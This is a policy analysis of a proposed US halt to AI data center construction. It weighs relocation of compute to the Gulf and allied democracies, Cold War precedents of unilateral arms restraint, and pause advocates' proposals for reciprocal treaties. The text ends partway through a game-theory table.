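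Among its other reasons, the company said the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, "up to half the world’s population," according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. Stargate UAE was also the first project in a program to build AI infrastructure with foreign governments, and it became possible when the Trump administration scrapped Biden-era limits on chip exports. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE* reports that the deal included Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites.

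Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the United Arab Emirates for a period that began in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026).

When companies explain where they build data centers, they mostly cite access to power. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying his biggest problem was power, not a surplus of chips. A Wall Street analyst told them that a site with available power would find customers at almost any electricity price. The Emirati government can order state utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American developer may wait years for a grid connection. Gulf money also attracts partners, but it has limits. The Saudi company Humain wants to depend less on its owners and is trying to raise $2.5 billion for a domestic data center fund.

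Local opposition could still add to these delays. The Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026) argues that blocking American data centers means building "less of that infrastructure here", but it names no project that moved abroad. The Carnegie paper argues in much more detail that relocation is a danger, but its American examples are developers who chose friendlier US states. Its closest example of a move abroad is in Europe, where some developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium because the German grid is congested. This suggests that a long enough delay can push projects into another country, but the cause was a shortage of grid capacity rather than local opposition, and the new host was a neighboring democracy.

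One Gulf contract could be an early case. Humain has reserved 50 megawatts of its planned Nvidia capacity for an American customer, starting in mid-2027. Neither company has published the customer's name or its reasons for choosing Saudi Arabia. The customer may want to serve users in the region, or it may have been unable to find power in the United States.

The lack of a documented case is good evidence that the present campaigns are not driving projects out of the United States. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a national moratorium, because developers have so far been able to choose other American states. If they lost that option and exports stayed legal, many companies would at least consider the Gulf, judging by the Carnegie model.

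The Gulf could not take most of the displaced capacity quickly. Rystad Energy's forecast implies that American developers will add about 30 gigawatts a year from 2027 to 2030. The full Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's target for 2030 total 8 gigawatts, about a quarter of what American developers would add in one year. Running 30 gigawatts continuously would use about 263 terawatt-hours a year, a third of the electricity the Gulf countries produced in 2023.

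Two new power plants could together supply only two of the campus's five gigawatts. The Emirates are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers.

### What a host government could do

The relocation version of the objection also assumes that a data center is more dangerous in an authoritarian country. How much more dangerous depends on what the host government could take from the site or force its owner to do.

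For someone who fears catastrophe, the most serious risk is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could run the model without paying to train it, and could train it further to remove its safeguards. A company must load the weights onto a site's chips even if it uses the site only to serve users, so the danger does not depend on where the model was trained. People with physical access to the machines have more opportunities to steal the weights than a distant hacker, and a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser is building Stargate UAE. The Carnegie paper describes the Gulf states' ties to the Chinese government as uncomfortably close, so stolen weights might reach Beijing.

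Companies could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting model weights and keeping their newest models in the United States. A stolen model would also become outdated, perhaps within months. But export controls could not undo a theft, because a thief can copy the weights endlessly and run them on chips that China already has.

American officials had directly approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers by 11 May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. Approvals for Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar total 370,000 chips, not counting those that the Emirates can now import without a license. Even if smugglers diverted all 370,000 to China, it would receive fewer than half as many chips as American officials had approved for it directly, though the Gulf chips are more advanced. Someone who accepts the licensed sales to China can't consistently treat diversion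 from the Gulf as a decisive objection.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in the Gulf, as they already do elsewhere, and their demand for foreign capacity is large. HeadTopics reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security refused requests by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips at sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is more than twice the number Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The November rule on remote access also covers data centers in the Gulf, but enforcing it requires operators to know who their customers are and report them honestly.

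A government could also seize a site or threaten to shut it down. Seizure would give it the buildings and chips but not the company's researchers or future models, and would endanger every later delivery. A threat might be more useful. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors compare countries that host a lot of compute to OPEC's oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit share of world supply could give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If the Emirates and Saudi Arabia finished their 8 gigawatts by then, they would have up to 8 percent of the total.

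Surveillance mainly endangers the people who live under these governments. The Carnegie paper says Gulf states want to use AI for "surveillance and social control". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. A government can also buy AI services from data centers abroad, but a foreign provider can cut it off. A provider can't do that if the state controls its own data centers at home, so who owns the chips matters as well as where they are. Under the Qatari approval, American companies may own up to two-thirds of the chips, while a state company receives at least a third.

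These risks are greatest when the host country controls the data center or decides who uses it. Some American projects would carry these risks if they moved to the Gulf. But the Gulf governments are also acquiring compute for themselves, and they have continued to do so while many data centers are being built in the United States.

### Allied democracies as alternative hosts

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors propose a coalition of democracies that would share the construction of AI data centers. They want a larger proportion of data centers to be in democratic countries, so that the United States depends less on the Gulf. Although they oppose the Sanders bill, they do not ask for more data centers overall.

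The coalition would have plenty of electricity. The United States generates about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year and China about 9,500, but the United States, Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain and India together would generate well over China's total. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate, and European investors could supply some of the capital.

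Allied countries have few large AI sites today. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's most powerful AI compute. All the major AI data centers reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The European Commission has promised up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but construction had not begun by June 2026. If they used as much power per chip as the Abilene site, all five would use about one gigawatt, compared with the 30 gigawatts that American developers are expected to add each year.

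Allies also build slowly. The Carnegie researchers estimate that getting from project approval to the first running chips typically takes 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and land permits. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months.

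By these estimates, the Emirates and Britain could benefit from a temporary American halt. If Congress stopped construction for one year, a company that waited and then built at home would have its data center after 36 months, 12 for the halt and 24 for construction. It could open one sooner in the Emirates and slightly sooner in Britain, but building in Germany or South Korea would take longer than waiting. Even the Emirati data center would open ten months after the halt ended. Companies with unfinished buildings or spare power abroad could move faster.

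The paper recommends ways for allies to build data centers faster. Governments could fast-track projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and charge fees to deter speculative applications. Data centers could also reduce their demand when the grid is under strain. According to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in the paper, doing so 1 percent of the time would let the United States and the European Union accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers. Coalition members could approve one another's investments faster and receive preferential access to American chips.

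These measures could make allies useful hosts over several years, but most would do little in the first year of a national moratorium. Even Finland, one of the strongest alternatives in the model, has too few transmission lines in some areas. The plan also depends on residents of allied countries accepting data centers that Americans have rejected. The researchers argue that spreading the construction would ease the burden on each country. This is plausible, but many American communities have objected to even a single data center.

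A law like the federal bill would also close this route, because Section 4 would stop chip exports to allies without comparable rules. Congress would therefore have to choose between keeping displaced compute in friendly countries and preventing its displacement altogether. People who mainly want democracies to stay ahead would prefer the first, while those who want a slower buildout have reason to prefer the second.

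### American leverage over sites abroad

Some supporters of a moratorium could accept that chips will move abroad but argue that Washington would still control them. American companies design the chips, and data centers replace them every three to six years, so a host country has to stay on good terms with its supplier. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China because they wanted Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department could also reverse the July rule and require licenses again.

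Using this leverage too often could push hosts toward Chinese suppliers, but for now those suppliers make too few chips. A one-gigawatt campus with Abilene's ratio of chips to power would need about 500,000 chips, slightly more than the H200-equivalents Chinese factories were expected to produce in all of 2026. Abilene's chips are also a newer generation than the H200. A Gulf government that broke with Washington would probably have to abandon most of its plans.

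That could change as Chinese production grows, and the United States also needs things from the Gulf. The Emirates host American troops and have more than $1 trillion invested in the American economy, according to the Commerce Department. An administration that relied on the Emirates in a war might hesitate to withhold chips from them over an AI safety rule. American leverage is therefore strongest when a host openly helps China and weaker when the dispute matters less to Washington's other interests.

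Masley adds that moving data centers abroad lets AI companies do and train more beyond the reach of the United States. He isn't certain this would be bad, since keeping all the data centers in one country could concentrate power there. But it would be a problem for anyone who hopes Congress will eventually restrict dangerous training runs.

Congress would keep more authority over American companies operating in the Gulf than over foreign ones. It could forbid OpenAI to train a model in Abu Dhabi, as it could in Texas, although inspectors would need Emirati permission to visit the site. It would have less power over Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, which has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at Neom in Saudi Arabia, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. To stop work at a site like that, Washington would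 have to use its controls on chip exports or persuade the Dutch and Saudi governments to help. If a halt in the United States let foreign companies buy the chips that American ones could no longer install, more of the world's compute would belong to companies over which Congress has less power.

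## Unilateral restraint in nuclear and biological arms control

Supporters of a national moratorium hope that China would respond to American restraint by doing the same. Washington and Moscow tried unilateral restraint several times, with nuclear tests, short-range nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The other side sometimes followed within days, and at other times carried on or cheated in secret.

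### Osgood's procedure

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known method for starting such an exchange in a 1962 book. He had noticed that each side in the Cold War answered hostile moves with hostile moves, and he thought peaceful moves could draw peaceful responses in the same way. In a talk that The Harvard Crimson covered in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the other side would misunderstand words until deeds clarified them. He suggested, for example, that the United States give up some of its foreign bases.

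Osgood called the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. A government that follows it takes these steps:

1. It publicly announces a limited concession, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form.
2. It carries out the concession without waiting for a promise in return.
3. If the other side responds, it takes a larger risk with the next concession.
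4. If the other side does not respond, it continues with small concessions for a considerable time.

The rules from Osgood's book, quoted in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also require the government to vary its concessions, so that some involve science, trade or culture instead of weapons. Osgood wanted the government to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout and to retaliate if the other side exploited a concession.

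The method is weakest at that last point. According to Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, Osgood's longer 1980 list of rules put much more emphasis on protecting the country that moves first. She also cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between rival states. A rival that behaves well in small matters may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and each round of concessions raises the stakes.

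### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first long pause in nuclear testing began with a Soviet announcement. On 31 March 1958, Moscow said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The timing suited the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests when the United States was about to begin one (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). President Eisenhower was angry. He went ahead with the American series and enlarged it so that the laboratories could collect more data before a possible pause.

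Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, however, told Eisenhower that other countries would not press Moscow to accept American proposals as long as the United States insisted on its freedom to test. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to study how to detect tests. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower announced the next day that the United States would stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did. Both sides rushed to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union did not finish until 3 November, three days late, but Eisenhower chose to overlook this.

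The moratorium then lasted almost three years. It is good evidence that restraint by one side can lead to restraint by the other, even when the weaker side moves first. Some American negotiators doubted that the Soviet offers were sincere. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, Alexander Akalovsky said that Moscow had pushed for a ban on atmospheric tests in 1957 because it knew Washington would refuse. The Soviet Union did stop testing, however, whatever its leaders privately wanted.

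The agreement began to weaken within months, when American scientists analyzed data from their last tests. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the monitoring posts would reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. This estimate later proved too pessimistic, but it led Washington to demand many more inspections inside the Soviet Union. American officials usually asked for 20 a year, but Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept three at most.

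Nobody caught the Soviet Union testing in secret, and in April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that it probably hadn't, since exposure would have been too embarrassing. But fear of future cheating weakened American support for the pause in testing. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted to resume testing because they thought delaying new weapons endangered national security. The Soviet military was also pressing Khrushchev to resume testing.

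A crisis over West Berlin made compromise harder. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in June 1961, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. The Soviet Union acted first, announcing on 30 August that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. The United States began underground tests on 15 September but had prepared them so hastily that they produced little useful data. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the pause did not lead to a lasting reduction in testing.

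### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Khrushchev later told an American envoy that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within another week the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August, eight weeks after the speech, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

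The sequence looks like Osgood's method, and Bidgood credits the method with helping Kennedy advance arms control. She notes that a supporter from Michigan sent Osgood's book to the White House, where it ended up in Kennedy's papers. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the Clinton St. Quarterly that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no other initiatives. The speech may have worked for the reasons Osgood gave, but nobody designed it to test his theory.

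Circumstances also helped it a great deal. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Kennedy, Khrushchev and British prime minister Harold Macmillan had been exchanging secret messages, and Kennedy announced in the speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to building a bomb. Khrushchev was quarreling with Beijing and wanted to isolate it. He also worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons.

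The United States gave up little by stopping first. It had carried out a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and could continue testing underground. Washington had already proposed a ban on all but underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea until late spring 1963. The main change that year was his interest in accepting. The speech probably made it easier for him to accept, but his reasons for doing so did not come from it.

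The treaty was also possible because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a government history from the 1960s, explains that American officials could not distinguish many underground explosions from earthquakes by seismic signals alone. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections a year. The American and British envoys then agreed to settle for a ban that needed no inspections, according to a second U.S. State Department note. Other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, partly by sampling the air.

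Testing therefore moved underground, where Burr and Montford say it became routine and helped both superpowers keep developing weapons. Some of those tests leaked radioactive material across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided publicly accusing each other of these possible breaches.

The exchange of concessions slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought its success had made Washington uncomfortable, because Moscow began to offer concessions of its own and the United States had to match them or spoil the new mood. Allies, especially West Germany, objected, and an election year was approaching. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations credits the 1963 treaty with helping to open the way to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and to decades of negotiations on the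 two countries' arsenals.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing or producing them. On paper, the convention was a greater success than the 1963 treaty, because it abolished a whole class of weapons.

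Nixon gave up biological weapons after a six-month review found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. But *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the American program had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. By then the army had bombs and spray tanks filled with anthrax and other agents. The weapons worked, but Nixon could do without them because the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads.

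Talks were already under way here too, as Britain had put forward a draft convention months before Nixon's speech. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. After signing, it secretly expanded its biological program, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*, even though it was one of the convention's three official custodians. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

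The convention included no inspections, and a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. Nixon really had stopped the work, but he had no way to show them. Restraint may therefore fail if a rival can't observe it, even when it is sincere.

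### Gorbachev's test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, though the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost 19 months.

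Gorbachev did much of what Osgood recommended. He announced the testing pause publicly, asked for a response and continued the pause for a long time without one. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, because detection had improved greatly since 1958 and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. President Reagan's administration still refused to stop testing. It suspected propaganda, because the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before the pause, and it also held that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In 1982 it had declined to resume talks on a complete test ban, so there was no negotiation for Gorbachev's offer to speed up.

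Reagan was willing to make other agreements with Gorbachev. Less than ten months after the moratorium ended, the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, a step Reagan had first proposed in 1981. A rival may thus reciprocate restraint only where it already wants a limit.

The moratorium had some influence inside the United States. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Supporters of an American halt in data center construction could hope for a similar effect in China, but the Chinese legislature does not challenge its government as Congress challenged Reagan.

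### The withdrawals of 1991 and the test ban of 1996

The fastest exchange of unilateral measures took place as the Soviet Union was collapsing. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take similar weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced comparable steps eight days later. Bush went further on 28 January 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the next day. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

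Koch explains that Bush told Moscow about his plan only hours in advance, and that very few of the American measures depended on a reply. Bush could act alone because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. Many could only have hit central European countries that were no longer Soviet allies. The two governments also had practice in reaching agreements, having signed a treaty on long-range weapons two months earlier. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, they shared an urgent worry that someone might seize warheads scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union.

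Neither side could fully verify what the other did, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it had promised to eliminate. Even so, the withdrawals removed thousands of weapons much faster than a treaty could have, which makes them the strongest case for Osgood's approach. They are a weaker guide to China in the 2020s, since Gorbachev led a bankrupt state that wanted Western help and could not afford its arsenal.

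Gorbachev's reply in October 1991 included another pause in nuclear testing, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992. Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which Bush reluctantly signed into law in October. President Clinton extended it the following year, and negotiations on a complete test ban began in January 1994. So the American moratorium was partly a response to other countries' earlier restraint, including the Soviet Union's.

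China did not join the pause and kept testing until 29 July 1996. It then announced a moratorium, less than two months before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. It had carried out about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and wanted to finish developing a newer generation of warheads before it stopped. France also broke its moratorium for a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996. The nuclear powers had another reason to conclude the treaty, since they had promised a test ban when they persuaded other countries in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

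The test ban treaty has never entered into force because all 44 countries named in it must ratify it first. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, China signed but did not ratify, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. But most countries have behaved as if the treaty were binding. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. A network of several hundred monitoring stations makes a sizable test hard to hide.

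### When the other side responded

McDonnell compares the 1958 moratorium with one failed attempt at cooperation and one successful one. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, and the Soviet Union refused within two weeks. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments settled a dispute over American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. McDonnell concludes that cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders care about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide.

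The later cases mostly fit these conditions, but they suggest that the country that acts first rarely gives up anything it badly needs. The table compares these cases with an American halt to data center construction.

| First move | Response | Could the rival check from outside? | Cost to the first mover | Talks already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | US halt after seven months; collapse in 1961 | Only for larger tests | Low at first | No, but they began that summer |
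| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Treaty after eight weeks | Yes | Low | Yes |
| US renunciation of germ weapons, 1969 | Convention in 1972, which Moscow secretly violated | No | Low | Yes |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | None | Mostly | Moderate | No |
| US withdrawal of short-range weapons, 1991 | Soviet withdrawal after eight days | Partly | Low | Yes, on other weapons |
| US test halt, 1992 | Treaty in 1996, after more Chinese and French tests | Mostly | Moderate | No, but they began in 1994 |
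| US data center halt | Unknown | Buildings yes, models no | High | No draft limits on compute |

The pattern shows how much a data center moratorium would differ from the precedents that look most encouraging. It can't establish what China would do, because there are so few cases and most involve the same two countries.

### How data centers compare

A large data center is easier to observe than a germ laboratory. It needs heavy power lines, gives off a lot of heat, and has cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's satellite tracking of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia suggests that each government could check whether the other had stopped building very large sites. In that respect, a halt in construction resembles the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

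Training is more like an underground test, which is hard to verify from a distance. Satellite images can't show whether a data center's chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, or whether a laboratory has found a way to train the same model with fewer chips. After 1963 the superpowers kept testing underground, where it was still legal. If data center construction were halted, companies would likewise turn to better algorithms, newer chips and smaller sites, and a foreign government would struggle to verify any limits on these without inspectors.

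Because of this difference, opponents of mutual limits would be wrong to cite the Soviet germ program as proof that China could hide a campus of several gigawatts built in violation of a ban. The program does give good reason to worry that a country could secretly break an agreement restricting what companies train, unless the agreement gives inspectors access.

Much of the public opposition to nuclear testing came from people who feared radioactive fallout. The 1963 test ban treaty removed most of the fallout but did not end the arms race, and the protest movement shrank afterwards. Local opposition to data centers could fade in the same way once residents had won quieter sites and lower bills.

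A data center freeze differs most from the historical cases in how much the first mover gives up. Kennedy, Nixon and Bush gave up nothing comparable to the share of the American lead that a one-year national freeze would use up. A larger concession should be more convincing, since a government that only wanted good publicity would make a smaller one. But it also lets the rival gain more by carrying on. Gorbachev's 19-month halt to nuclear testing is the nearest precedent for keeping up a major concession while the other side ignores it, and it ended without the United States reciprocating.

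Even if the United States and China stopped adding compute on the same day, the halt would favor the United States by preserving its advantage of roughly seven to one for as long as the agreement lasted. McDonnell sees the same imbalance in 1958, when a test ban would have preserved the American lead, and finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed one. Khrushchev feared inspection because, he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". For the same reason, China might object to foreigners counting its chips.

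China's record on nuclear tests suggests that it would want to catch up before limiting itself. It rejected the 1963 test ban treaty, which it saw as directed against it, and tested its first bomb the following year. In the 1990s it stopped testing only after completing the tests it wanted. China was much poorer and weaker than its rivals both times, and it may judge AI differently if its leaders believe that the technology endangers China as well. But restraint by other countries did not bring a prompt Chinese response in either case.

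The events of 1963 and 1991 are consistent with Carlsmith's argument that a credible sign of willingness can make cooperation more likely. Neither case shows that the sign was enough, since Moscow had strong reasons of its own to respond. Carlsmith also warns that a government that does not believe in the danger will race regardless, which describes the United States in 1985 well. Reagan feared nuclear war, but his administration did not regard American tests as a cause of it. The Washington Examiner makes the opposite claim, that rules follow power, but 1958 is an exception. The Soviet Union had the weaker arsenal and stopped testing first, and the United States joined it because refusing looked bad.

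A halt in construction would also be harder to reverse than a halt in testing. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but the lack of preparation spoiled the results. If China used an American halt to build faster, a company that had not started construction would need about two years to open a new data center. The delay would be shorter if companies were allowed to finish buildings and power connections but had to leave the halls empty, and satellites could show whether the cooling equipment was running.

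The federal bill does too much at once by Osgood's rules. It would begin with a complete halt, and nothing China did would affect when that halt ended. The bill's export rule is a kind of invitation to reciprocate, but so many of the bill's conditions are domestic that Chinese officials could easily conclude that the halt was a response to American voters and had little to do with China.

The United States could follow Osgood's method more closely by postponing one planned one-gigawatt campus, announcing the reason in advance and inviting China to postpone a site too. This would remove about 0.6 percent of the American capacity that Rystad Energy expects by the end of 2029 and, by the formula used for the state pauses, delay American models by 12 to 18 hours. If China did nothing, the United States could go ahead with construction, having lost almost nothing. If China agreed, postponing an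 equal amount of capacity would be a larger sacrifice for it than for the United States, so it would probably offer a smaller site or ask the United States to postpone a larger one.

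## Pause advocates' proposals for reciprocal limits

The campaigns against data centers ask the United States to stop building regardless of what China does. Most groups that want a pause in AI development instead ask for a treaty that would bind both countries. The race objection is much stronger against stopping alone than against stopping together, so it matters which a group wants and whether one can lead to the other.

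### Treaty first

PauseAI, a network of volunteers coordinated by a small nonprofit, has groups in more than 15 countries. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. The group wants to stop only the development of the largest general-purpose models, until developers can build provably safe ones and the public has democratic control over them.

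PauseAI (2024) proposed that every member of the United Nations sign a treaty under which an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and new releases. Developers could train a model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Companies had passed GPT-4 long before 2026, so without a safety guarantee they could not train anything as good as the models they already sell.

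The research institute MIRI has drafted an agreement that would start with fewer countries, in a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that superhuman AI developed with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

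The United States and China have received about 82 percent of the world's new compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so an agreement between them would cover most new compute. The campaigner Holly Elmore writes in *Pause World* that a treaty between the two countries would be an improvement and a good base for a wider one.

PauseAI organizers da Rui and Fournes reject a long American halt without China, calling a unilateral pause "no long-term answer" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They think a pause requires visible public support, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and enough organization to act when an event alarms governments. PauseAI works mainly on public support and leaves most of the drafting of the framework to groups such as MIRI.

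The two organizers are also wary of the wider anti-AI movement. They note that parts of the industry portray data center opponents as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they fear that PauseAI would lose credibility if people mistook it for a rebel group. Anyone who hopes to turn the local campaigns into a global pause can't assume PauseAI will help.

### Pausing on a condition

Under some proposals, governments or companies would agree now to stop later. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wants each party's pause to depend on the others. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his plan, in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, the United States and China do the same, and an international pause follows, so the United States never stops by itself. A Fudan University analysis describes a similar idea from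 Anthropic, in which laboratories in several countries would stop together under effective verification.

Other proposals would make a pause depend on the level of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would start a pause when AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. Alexander's post combines the two conditions in an imagined debate, where a supporter suggests that the United States and China build the infrastructure for a pause and agree on a red line that would start it and green lines that would end it. Companies in both countries could keep running existing models throughout the pause.

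Under a conditional pause, the United States gives up none of its lead until the condition is met, so the proposal largely avoids the race objection. Its weakness lies in deciding when to trigger the pause. A country close to superintelligence would have the strongest reasons to dispute that anyone had crossed the red line, and the other country would know this when it signed.

### Starting alone

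In the Astral Codex Ten debate, the supporter says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" This fairly describes the pause groups' main demand, but PauseAI's texts are less consistent. Its 2024 proposal says that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause right now, but adds that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long unless others stop too. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any single country to pause, and its *Mitigating pause failures* warns that a national pause could let a less cooperative country build the first artificial general intelligence. Together, these texts support the United States pausing first, but not a long pause without China.

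Under the federal moratorium bill, a halt to American data center construction would start without any Chinese commitment. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

Some writers defend slowing without a treaty because they expect China to slow anyway. *America First*, an essay written after an open letter about pacing AI progress, starts from the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on American models. If they do, American companies could slow the whole field by coordinating among themselves. They could also preserve the American lead by delaying the release of new capabilities while still improving their models internally. *America First* describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each Chinese model derives from American ones.

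This plan does little to address fears about the most advanced system in existence, because its developers would still improve it in private. A data center moratorium, by contrast, would slow the training of new models, but companies could still sell access to their best ones, which Chinese laboratories could continue to copy.

One supporter of international agreements has a more basic objection to the United States slowing down alone. He argues that this would also slow China somewhat but still narrow the gap, and that a close race would leave neither country time for safety work when the danger is greatest. He thinks the United States would have used up its lead early, when it was least useful. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where a country can give up part of its arsenal as a gesture and still deter an attack. He advises campaigners to ask directly for an international agreement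 and to avoid interim goals that would do harm if the agreement never came.

One forecast suggests that a mutual limit on data centers would gain much more time if governments agreed on it early, before they had clear proof of danger. The forecaster used a model of AI research to estimate what would happen if compute for experiments and training stopped growing. In the model, a stop at the start of 2027 delayed fully automated programming from 2030 to 2039, while a stop at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much research relies on compute, and they assume that all the leading developers obey the halt.

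### What a country gains by slowing

Simple games can show when slowing is worthwhile for a country acting in its own interest. The table uses hypothetical numbers. Each is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice, and the other country faces the same numbers.

| Game | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
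| Every race ends in catastrophe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

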